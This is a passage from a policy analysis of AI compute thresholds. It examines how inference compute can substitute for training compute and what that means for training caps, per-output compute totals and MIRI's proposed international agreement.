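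6 N D_pretrain + k × 2 N D_inference = M × (6 N D_pretrain + 2 N D_inference)

Subtracting the smaller model's training from both sides and dividing by 2 N D_inference gives

k = M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

The first M is the inference the larger model would have used. The second term is the training compute saved, spread over the tokens generated in use, and the 3 appears because a training token takes three times as many FLOP as an inference token. For a model 14 times larger, the results are:

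| Tokens generated in use, compared with pre-training tokens | Inference multiple (k) for equal total compute |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many | about 18 |
| The same number | 53 |
| A tenth as many | 404 |

A lightly used model can therefore devote hundreds of times its ordinary inference compute to each question before the larger model would need less compute in total. With heavy use, the limit is only slightly more than 14 times, because training is then a small part of the larger model's total compute.

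Snell and colleagues tested the comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. They fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models to revise its answers or to score the steps of a solution, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They assumed three levels of use, from lightest to heaviest, for which the formula gives the smaller model about 258, 63 and 16 times its ordinary inference. On easy questions the smaller model tended to do better even at the heaviest level. There, 16 times the inference replaced 14 times the training, so the rate was at most about 1.05. On the hardest questions extra inference barely helped and the larger model was usually the better choice, so no single rate applies even within this benchmark.

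Two features of the test favoured the smaller model. The larger one was trained on the same amount of text, although a developer with 14 times the compute could probably have done better by also adding text. The researchers also used 2,048 attempts at each question to sort the questions by difficulty, and left those attempts out of the compute totals. Adjusting how the model spent inference at each level of difficulty let it match simple repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. This is another improvement in method that lowers r without changing the training total.

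A training cap would make the larger model illegal, so the developer would have a reason to increase inference compute well past the point where the two models' total compute is equal. Snell's matching factor is useful for planning a compute budget, but it does not limit how much inference compute a capped developer would use.

A developer can also prepare for heavy inference during training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the number of attempts per problem (k) together, with one budget for training and another for inference. They call the result Train-to-Test scaling laws. One version predicts the error as

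error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Making more attempts shrinks only the last term. However many attempts the model makes, the terms for too few parameters and too little text remain, so this equation also has a plateau.

Chinchilla scaling, the usual rule for getting the lowest error from a training budget, recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Roberts and colleagues find that a developer who plans on repeated sampling should train a much smaller model on much more text. In one comparison, two models each had 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute and the same inference budget. The Chinchilla-sized model, with 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts and solved 27.3% of a word-prediction test. The smaller model, with 37 million parameters and roughly 3,000 training tokens per parameter, could make about 27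 attempts and solved 49.9%.

This study identifies a choice that a training cap leaves open. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens, or one with 25 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion. Both comply with the cap, but the smaller model can make four attempts at a task with the inference compute the larger one uses for a single attempt. The study does not estimate how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace.

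However, applying these results to the models a treaty would cover is a large extrapolation. The 106 models had at most 901 million parameters and did eight simple tasks. An attempt counted as correct if any of its samples was, so the results assume a perfect verifier. The winning score on one task was 0.14%. Fine-tuning brought the best model size somewhat closer to what the usual rule recommends, though it was still far smaller.

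### What released models show

For more recent models, Ruiloba Portilla combined public benchmark runs with estimates of training compute. He sorted the models into bands by training compute and averaged the ten best scores in each band at different levels of token use. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These token counts seem to be totals for a run through the benchmark, not for one question.

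He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. For a rate of 1.4, the less trained models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. His token counts give a rate of about 1.2, close to what Jones found in Hex.

That figure is in tokens, not FLOP, and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters. Generating 14 times the tokens would then take only 4.5 times the FLOP, a rate of about 0.7. The reduction can be much smaller in practice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token, and with that ratio the rate would be about 1. The rate between two such models, measured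 in FLOP, is therefore probably between 0.7 and 1.

The better number for the effective-compute formula is 1.2, because the formula compares a model with itself. The model's size stays the same, so 14 times the tokens means about 14 times the FLOP. This assumes that both groups of models ordinarily use about the same number of tokens.

Either figure could be well off. Each band of training compute covers half an order of magnitude, so two models from these bands could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders, which would put r between 0.8 and 2.3. For most closed models, training compute is an estimate. The groups also contain different models, built at different times by different companies. If the models with less training compute that used 1.6 million tokens were newer and better designed, some of the apparent effect of extra tokens came from better training methods, and the real rate is higher. On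 a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found a gap of about one order of magnitude between neighbouring groups.

The two gpt-oss models allow a fairer comparison because OpenAI released them together, each with several levels of reasoning effort. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern. In their results, inference replaced training well only where the smaller model already had a reasonable chance of success.

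Together, the estimates make a rate between 1 and 2 a sensible assumption for tasks within a model's reach, and the best-supported central figure is about 1.2. None of them comes from a controlled experiment on this year's strongest models. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, which suggests that the useful range has grown since 2023, but an exchange rate can't be calculated from this finding without the models' training compute.

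### Why developers balance the two kinds of spending

The exchange rate also affects how a company divides its chips between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) to train a model and 100 to run it for all its users. If r is 1, the developer could train with ten times the compute, provide answers of the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, and use 20 zettaFLOP in total instead of 101.

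The same reasoning works for other rates. Let T be the compute for training and I the total for inference. Cutting training by a small factor saves compute in proportion to T, and making up for it costs extra inference in proportion to r × I. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so

T = r × I

With r at 1.2, the developer should put about 55% of its compute into training and 45% into inference. With r at 2, the split is two-thirds to one-third. Only a rate above 10 or below 0.1 would make one share more than ten times the other, and none of the evidence suggests a rate like that. Epoch AI compared this prediction with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A model of that period trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each took three times as much compute as a generated token, so training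 and inference used similar amounts of compute.

The result no longer holds once a developer has used up the available trades between training and inference compute. Demand for a model is also hard to predict before training it, and the chips that later run the model may be cheaper than the ones that trained it. Epoch AI offers the argument as a reason to expect training and inference compute to be of similar orders of magnitude, not as a prediction of any particular company's accounts.

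A training cap would push the developer away from this balance. Suppose r is 1 and a developer would ideally use 10^25 FLOP for training and the same for inference. If a cap limits training to 10^24 FLOP, giving the same users answers of the same quality would take 10^26 FLOP of inference. Total compute would rise about fivefold, or about tenfold if r were 1.4. Few companies would use that much compute for every request. They would more likely accept weaker answers for most users and save heavy inference for the work where quality is most valuable. Villalobos and Atkinson expected something like this even without a cap, with the most capable versions of a model reserved for internal use or a few customers.

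A limit on inference alone would have the opposite effect, because developers would train for longer so that each answer needed less compute. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that by training a smaller model on more text, a developer can cut inference compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude in exchange for using 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute. Beyond that point, training the smaller model for longer is no longer an efficient way to save inference compute.

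### Will heavy inference stay expensive?

A developer pays for training once but for inference on every task, so the price of inference partly determines how many people can use it in place of training compute. Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether this cost will last.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares inference with only the reinforcement-learning stage of training. From OpenAI's published results, Ord concludes that 100 times the inference brings the same gain as 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, an exchange rate of 0.5 in the notation used here. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because they started with so little, but Ord expects further increases of that size to become impractical soon. Most future gains from reasoning models would then have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the compute needed for each use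 by orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too limited for such a precise comparison. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times the inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, which is where the factor of 10,000 comes from. But OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, and the chart has few points. Epoch AI acknowledges that later models roughly fit Ord's ratio, but better training methods have probably steepened the reinforcement-learning slope since. In one study of smaller runs, a newer reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

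Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often more efficient when a model can already do a task, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use long outputs well. This limits how literally readers should take a rate of 0.5. A developer near a training cap might save compute by cutting reinforcement learning and running the model for longer, but a model with too little reinforcement learning would plateau early.

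They disagree more sharply about how costs change over time. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold per year. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 in inference today would cost $500 in two years.

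Higher estimates are less reliable. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard collection of benchmarks at a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. He cites two other estimates based on token prices, 50 (the median from earlier Epoch AI work) and 82. His figure depends heavily on the method. Weighting the trends by their precision gives a factor of 32,000 a year, and leaving out one outlying score level reduces that to 27. Epoch AI now distrusts its earlier estimate because the estimate didn't account for the longer outputs of reasoning models and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks.

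Redwood Research also disputes Ord's view that the hourly cost of the most capable AI work has been rising exponentially. In its analysis, AI's cost as a share of the human labour cost has not increased from one frontier model to the next, measured on tasks that each model completes half the time. The length of task that AI could complete still doubled about every three months when spending per task was limited to 1/32 of the human cost. These measurements support Greenblatt's suspicion that recent progress came mostly from better models. Heavier spending on inference would add to that progress.

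Ord and Epoch AI could both be partly right. Ord describes the cost of getting the most out of the newest model, while Epoch AI describes how quickly the price of that level of performance falls afterwards. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, work that needs 100 times the ordinary inference budget today would fall to the ordinary price in two to three years.

A training cap might slow that decline, because part of it comes from new models that reach the same score with fewer tokens or parameters, and a cap would make some of those models illegal to train. Cheaper chips and more efficient software for running models would still lower prices. A cheaper chip lowers the price of running 10,000 times as much inference without changing the number of operations, so a fixed limit in FLOP would become cheaper to reach every year.

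## Should training and inference be added into one total?

The case for a single total depends on whether developers can replace training compute with inference compute. If they can, limiting only one gives them an incentive to use more of the other. A cap on the sum would remove that incentive. Developers would have less compute overall but could still divide it however gave the best results.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues think it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance, because policymakers may otherwise underestimate what a model can do. Policymakers could still account for inference without adding it to the training total. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen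 and write separate rules for inference.

### Everything behind one output

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers the most fully worked-out total. It proposes that governments cap all the computation behind any single output of an AI model. The cap would start at 10^27 FLOP, and governments could change it later. A second cap would limit the FLOP/s at which a system runs.

*Keep the Future Human* defines Output Compute, in its *Appendixes*, as the total FLOP in an output's compute causal graph. The graph is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the model's processing of the request, the training of the model and the preparation of its training data. Doubtful cases count, so a developer needs a clear reason to leave out any earlier computation that had a physical way to affect the output.

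If some of the inputs came from AI, the count also includes the computation used to produce them, and so on back to the last point where a human made a significant change. Suppose a model summarises a report that a different model wrote, and each took 10^24 FLOP to train. If nobody edited the report before it was summarised, the summary has an Output Compute of at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That minimum falls to 10^24 FLOP if a person substantially rewrote the report first, because the count then excludes the model that wrote the original.

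Failed experiments also don't count if people reject them. If a developer trains several models and people choose one to keep, only that one counts. The same logic would have an odd effect on repeated sampling. If a program picks the best of 1,000 attempts, they all count, because a different result in any one could have changed the choice, but if a person picks, the 999 rejected attempts might not count.

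### One output or all users?

The example model from the first section has 100 billion active parameters and took 10^24 FLOP to train. A query that uses a million tokens, a thousand times as many as an ordinary 1,000-token reply, takes 10^6 × 2 × 10^11, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Even this heavy test-time scaling adds only 0.00002% to the training compute.

Suppose a treaty capped Output Compute at 10^24 FLOP, the same level as the training cap that Scher and colleagues propose. A developer could comply by using 1% less than that for training. That would leave 10^22 FLOP for each output, enough for 50 billion tokens, or 50 million times the length of an ordinary reply. Aguirre's own limit is a thousand times higher, and the example model could use almost 5 quadrillion tokens on a single output without reaching it.

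This may be why Keep the Future Human can use two versions of the rule without much consequence. Its main text applies the 10^27 FLOP limit to all the compute behind an output, while the sample implementation in its appendixes applies the limit to training. Both versions permit almost the same models. They differ mainly for systems that combine several separately trained models, because Output Compute includes the training of each one.

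Inference adds up under the recursive count when AI systems work for long periods without people. If 1,000 copies of the example model pass work to one another and each handles 10 million tokens a day, they use 2 × 10^21 FLOP a day in total. After 500 days, their latest output could depend on as much inference compute as training compute. If a person significantly changed the work along the way, the chain of inference behind the output would be shorter.

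A legislator could instead add a model's training compute to all the compute it ever uses to answer anyone's queries. Aguirre doesn't propose this, and his causal graph for an answer leaves out other users' queries because they can't change that answer. The example model's inference compute equals its training compute after 5 trillion tokens, so under a joint cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP the developer would have to switch the model off at that point.

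Large providers process 5 trillion tokens quickly. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. At that rate, 5 trillion tokens take 68 minutes. The figure covers many products and models, some of them probably much smaller than the example, and it seems to include the text they read as well as the text they write, since Pichai describes tokens as the units of data that Google's models process. Even if the average model had only 5 billion active parameters, a month of this use would take 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 32 times the example model's training compute. Pichai also says that top companies each process about a trillion tokens a day, so one such customer could use up the example model's allowance in five days.

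Five billion people who each asked for one ordinary reply would also use up the allowance, though none of them would get better work than the model usually produces. Someone who used 10 million tokens to design a weapon would use two millionths of it. A total over all users therefore rises with a model's popularity and barely reflects how much any one person has used it.

Developers could also get around such a total. They could train a smaller model on more text, as Roberts and colleagues recommend for repeated sampling. A version of the example model with a quarter of the parameters, trained with the same compute, could serve 20 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. If each model had its own allowance, a developer could also train a near-identical replacement whenever a model used up its allowance.

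### Ratios and sums

Both ways of adding go wrong for the same reason, which is that capability depends on ratios. Up to the plateau, multiplying inference by ten makes up for dividing training by some factor, whatever the starting amounts. A sum depends on absolute amounts, and the example model's training took five billion times as much compute as one of its ordinary replies. Multiplying the smaller number by a thousand is a big change in the ratio and a tiny one in the sum. The table compares the two measures, with an exchange rate of 1.2 and no plateau:

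| Change to the example model | Increase in the plain total for one output | Gain in effective training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the ordinary inference | 0.00002% | about 320× |
| 10,000 times the ordinary inference | 0.0002% | about 2,150× |
| Twice the training compute | 100% | 2× |

Gains on many tasks would level off well before reaching those in the first two rows. But even a 10× gain would be five times as large as the gain from doubling training compute, and the plain total would show almost none of it.

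Epoch AI derives the general relationship from two assumptions. Let T be training compute, I the inference compute for all uses, and f(T, I) the amount of work the model does. First, doubling I doubles the work, because the developer can run twice as many copies. Second, dividing T by any factor x and multiplying I by x^r leaves the work unchanged, where r is the exchange rate. Choosing x = T gives

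f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^r)

and, by the first assumption, the work is then proportional to

I × T^r

Training and inference compute multiply each other's effect, so the same total can produce very different amounts of work depending on how it is split. Epoch AI estimates that r is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and expects the tradeoff to hold over only a few orders of magnitude. If r is 1, a developer that splits 2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly between training and inference gets about five times as much work as one that uses 1.9 × 10^26 for training and 10^25 for inference.

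When r is 1, splitting compute evenly between training and inference gives the most work for a given total. A cap on training compute plus all users' inference compute therefore limits the total work a model can do, and halving the cap cuts that maximum to a quarter. This could matter to a government worried about how much labour AI systems perform, but it is little help to one worried about what a model can do on a single dangerous task.

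### Converting inference before counting it

The obvious repair is to convert inference into training compute first. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a score for this, which they call straightforward but imperfect:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the amounts, so the score, like capability, depends on ratios. The exchange rate between training and inference is the ratio of the weights, a/b.

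Suppose a law capped the score at that of the example model giving an ordinary reply. With a rate of 1.2, a model with a tenth of the training compute could use 16 times as much inference compute on a task, and one with a hundredth could use about 250 times as much. The joint total would then limit the inference compute for each task, and the limit would be lower for models with more training compute.

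Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, turn this idea into a legal rule. They count the inference compute used for each request, not the cumulative amount needed to serve all users. The regulator converts any inference compute above the ordinary level for a model of that size into training compute, then checks whether the result passes the threshold. For most tasks, they assume that two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference compute replace about two of training compute.

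Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, whose ordinary inference compute they put at about 10^11 FLOP. If the developer uses 10^15 FLOP for inference instead, they convert the extra four orders of magnitude into two orders of magnitude of training. This brings the total to 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

The increase from 10^11 to 10^15 in the example is four orders of magnitude, not the stated three. At an exchange rate of 1.5, which matches the paper's assumption of three orders of magnitude for two, the total would be 4.6 × 10^26, unless the model had already reached its plateau.

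The baseline causes more trouble. A model of that size needs around 10^11 FLOP for a single token, so a 1,000-token reply uses about 1,000 times the supposedly ordinary amount. Read literally, the rule would treat almost every model trained with 10^24 FLOP as a 10^26 FLOP model. A workable law would have to define an ordinary request, but what is ordinary keeps changing. A few hundred tokens might have been a fair baseline for a chatbot in 2023, but an agent fixing software today can use millions.

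The law would also need an exchange rate, and the total depends heavily on it. With 10,000 times the ordinary inference, a 10^24 FLOP model counts as 10^28 FLOP at a rate of 1, where ten times the inference counts as ten times the training, and as 10^26 at a rate of 2, where it takes a hundred times the inference. Snell and colleagues' results show that no single rate is right for every task, and a developer selling access to a general-purpose model can't know in advance what kind of task each customer will bring.

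If the formula has no stopping point, an agent that runs for weeks without making progress could push its model over the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos expect most capabilities to level off once inference has replaced about two orders of magnitude of training, but think it could take three to four for mathematics and coding. The law would therefore need at least two stopping points. These would also have to rise as models improved, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models plateau later on many tasks.

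A treaty body could have the power to update the exchange rate, just as the AI Act already lets the European Commission amend its threshold as technology changes. But the rate also depends on the software around a model. If somebody found a better way to choose among a model's attempts, the regulator might lower the rate, and a model could then exceed the threshold with no change in its training or in anyone's inference budget.

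Training also ends before anyone knows how people will use the model. Under a converted total, a developer could train a model within the cap and find a year later that one customer had used enough inference compute to push it over. Regulators could avoid this by counting the most compute the developer allows per request, which they could establish before release. That would still miss a customer who makes a thousand ordinary requests and keeps the best answer, as well as anyone who runs a published model on their own chips. Aguirre's causal graph covers both cases in principle, though someone would have to keep the records.

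California's legislators drafted a related equivalence test, then dropped it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 on common benchmarks. The final version used fixed figures for compute and cost, and the governor vetoed the bill. Even the draft test required judging only what a given amount of training would produce, which is easier than judging the effect of inference that hasn't happened yet.

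Pistillo and Villalobos also have doubts. Extra inference makes every use of a model more expensive, so developers may rarely find it a worthwhile way to avoid a threshold. The expense would probably matter less to a user with one important task and a large budget than to the developer of a mass-market product. They also worry about how many models a regulator would have to watch. If inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute on mathematics and coding tasks, models far below the threshold matter, and when they wrote there were already hundreds above 10^23 FLOP. With a cap of 10^24, a regulator would have to consider models trained with as little as 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could supply in about three days. Models that small would probably plateau too early to be dangerous, but the rule itself gives a regulator no basis for excluding them.

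### A crude total as a backstop

Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability. He still argues for it because people can measure and verify it, so it can serve as a hard backstop behind other rules such as liability and licensing. He wants definitions to be as crisp as possible for anything governments prohibit outright, and a plain total needs no exchange rate, baseline or list of tasks.

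His version also has a practical advantage that has little to do with test-time scaling. It counts every computation behind an output, so a developer gains nothing by describing training as inference or by moving work into data preparation, both of which could help it under a cap on training alone. Inspectors would also have fewer arguments about which category a computation belongs to.

But the total is less precise than it sounds. A company could have an employee edit the material passing between its AI systems, and a court would then have to decide whether the edits were significant. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that people don't generally agree on how to measure the compute behind a model, and that companies don't always track it. A developer could claim that it had spread the compute over several models, or that much of it was wasted. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build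 AGI* acknowledges that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, include less compute than Aguirre's method does. Aguirre proposes that standards organisations settle the rules. Companies would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically certified total to each output.

The cap also needs a wide margin for error. Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP when no AI system had used that much in training. If 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra inference can replace one order of magnitude of training compute, a model trained just under his limit and given 100 times the ordinary inference could perform like one trained with 46 times as much compute. Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that pace, a fixed limit would allow the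 equivalent of about 100 times as much compute after five years. He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap or eventually replace it with rules based on risk or capability.

The per-output total is a reasonable backstop. It barely restricts developers who would have complied with a training cap anyway, and it removes some opportunities for creative accounting. But it limits inference so weakly that a government adopting it should treat it as a training cap with more thorough bookkeeping. A total over all users is just as easy to state, but it would shut down popular models while allowing the concentrated use that worries regulators most. The converted total comes closest to measuring capability but would be the hardest to enforce. Its formula is more useful for drafting a training cap, since drafters can use it to estimate how much inference might add to a model's capability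 and lower the cap to compensate.

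## Can a training cap be set low enough to leave inference uncounted?

A government could cap training alone and set the cap low enough to allow for whatever inference will add. It would decide how capable the strongest permitted model may be, estimate how far extra inference could raise a model's performance, and lower the cap to compensate. Nobody would have to record each user's inference compute. But every developer would be limited to a smaller model, including those whose users only want quick replies.

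The MIRI agreement comes closest to this approach. It limits training strictly and puts no ceiling on the compute people use to run a model:

| Compute used | Training a new model | Further training of a model from before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring | Only with approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring | Illegal |
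| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal | Illegal |

In the middle bands, US and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes running a finished model. In their commentary, however, they want the ban on AI research to cover better algorithms for inference as well as for training. They also want the technical body to watch for new ways of getting more out of old models, such as a prompting method that greatly improves an old model's score on an important test. If it finds one, it can propose lower thresholds.

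The draft articles are looser than the commentary. The list of restricted research includes training methods, chip design and new kinds of AI, but not inference methods, though a general clause about research that advances toward superintelligence might cover them. The technical body can test models trained or retrained under the agreement, but not older models that nobody has retrained. Negotiators could easily close both gaps. They would need to, because a safety margin for inference is reliable only while inference methods stay about as good as they were when the drafters set the margin.

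### Why 10^24?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so the team chose a level well below that of the leading models of 2025. They admit they are betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train one with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins.

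A run of that size costs around a million dollars. The cap would have ruled out OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took about 5.5 × 10^23. Part of the gap between the cap and the frontier allows for delay. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. It adds that recent data suggest a much faster fall.

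The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. It also fits the agreement's hardware rules, which leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The agreement limits further training to 10^23 FLOP because many older models are already public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can prevent large modifications.

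The team also considered that setting the cap too low would deprive people of useful AI that was never dangerous. A reader commenting on MIRI's post predicted political resistance, since the EU's threshold for extra duties is ten times the cap and California's is a hundred times the cap.

Although MIRI lists inference among the weaknesses of FLOP thresholds, the team doesn't say how much of the margin is meant for it.

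### How much of the margin would inference use?

The formula for effective training compute gives a rough answer. Suppose a developer trains a model right up to the cap and somebody runs it with 100 times the usual inference. The last column of the table shows where the cap would have to be if drafters wanted that model to perform no better than a 10^24 FLOP model does in ordinary use:

| Exchange rate | A 10^24 FLOP model with 100× inference performs like | Cap needed to hold performance at the 10^24 level |
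|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1.2 | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1.4 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

Ruiloba Portilla reports the rate of 1.4, and his token counts imply 1.16. For every rate in the table, fully compensating for 100 times the inference would lower the cap to 10^23 FLOP or less. With a rate of 1.2, the cap would be close to MIRI's monitoring threshold, and even gpt-oss-20b would be 25 times too large. Lowering the cap that far would be excessive if the dangerous level is much higher than 10^24, as MIRI hopes.

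It is more useful to calculate how far the model would remain from the 2025 frontier after all the likely gains. Two years of threefold annual algorithmic progress would make a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model by 2025 standards. If each 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra inference match one order of magnitude of extra training, using 100 times the inference raises the equivalent to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord puts the post-training of xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, at about 10^26 FLOP, and cites a report that its pre-training took roughly the same amount.

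On these assumptions, a model at the cap with heavy inference would roughly match the 2025 frontier in ordinary use. MIRI didn't consider those frontier models dangerous in the sense that matters for the agreement, so the margin seems to cover two years' delay and a hundredfold increase in inference, but not much more. This estimate treats the two gains as independent and assumes that a model can use 100 times the inference, which many models can't do on many tasks.

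Errors about the plateau matter more here than errors about the exchange rate. If the true rate is 1.2 and the drafters assumed 1.4, they underestimate the gain from 100 times the inference by a factor of 1.7. If they assumed that improvement stops at 100 times the inference and it continues to 1,000 times, they underestimate the maximum gain by a factor of almost seven.

### Could a 10^24 model perform like a 10^27 model?

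In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual inference to perform as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. That gain would use up the whole margin. Ruiloba Portilla replies that his data slightly weaken this worry, because performance levels off as token use rises and models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget.

The two don't really disagree about the exchange rate. At a rate of 1.4, a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute would lift the model to 7 × 10^26, close to Ord's figure, and at 1.16 it would reach 2.8 × 10^27. The reply therefore holds only if the plateau comes well before a 10,000-fold increase.

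The early plateau that Ruiloba Portilla found may come from comparing different models. For each of four benchmarks, he sorted published test runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. The averages flatten at the high end, but they could flatten or fall there because few strong models used that many tokens, even if each strong model would have kept improving. Finding a model's plateau requires giving that same model more and more compute, as McFadyen and colleagues did when they found that newer models plateaued later.

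The token budgets are also much smaller than the one in Ord's example, which would require about 10 million tokens per question. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 1.6 million tokens that the less trained models needed to reach 70% come to about 8,000 per question. Scores at a few thousand tokens are weak evidence of how models would perform with millions.

His observation that better-trained models always score higher is sound, and it means that the most capable systems will still need a lot of training. But it doesn't help a drafter much, because the drafter needs to know whether a model at the cap can reach some dangerous level of capability. It might, even if a larger model would get there more efficiently.

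The biggest omission is repeated sampling with filtering, the method most likely to greatly improve a small model's performance. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his analysis doesn't capture it. Ord's example is roughly in line with what Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible when answers are easy to check, though they had little confidence in their largest figures.

Ord's own evidence for such large budgets is also weak. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could make good use of 10,000 times its own ordinary budget. He also says that getting past current plateaus takes substantial research and engineering, though companies are already working on it.

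Ruiloba Portilla thinks training thresholds should still allow for a jump in capability from inference, and he leaves the size of that allowance open. His data support an allowance of one or two orders of magnitude for answering questions in a single attempt, but not for hacking or formal mathematics, where a program can check the result. A drafter worried mainly about those tasks would be wiser to allow for three orders of magnitude. To keep performance no higher than that of a 10^26 FLOP model, the drafter would then set the cap at 10^23 FLOP.

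### Models that already exist

A low cap on new training doesn't restrict models that developers have already trained. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and the agreement lets people keep using them. With an exchange rate of 1.2, 100 times the usual inference would make a 10^26 FLOP model perform like a 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP model. That is 100 times the level a new model at the 10^24 cap could reach with the same increase in inference. Lowering the cap to 10^23 wouldn't reduce the level the existing model could reach.

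Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting limits below the existing maximum. That treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, whereas the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would leave every existing model in use. Models with public parameters would be hard to withdraw anyway, because anyone may have copied them.

The agreement is therefore safe only if existing models are harmless even with heavy inference. Scher and colleagues cautiously judged in August 2025 that they were, writing that existing AI didn't obviously seem capable enough for its use to bring superintelligence much closer. They add that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. This is their main reason for wanting to stop early.

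The longer governments wait to sign an agreement, the more capable the exempted models will be. An agreement signed now would exempt models that did not exist when Scher and colleagues wrote, including some that AISI has since found to succeed almost every time on its longest narrow hacking exercises. In the version of the agreement published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further advances could weaken it.

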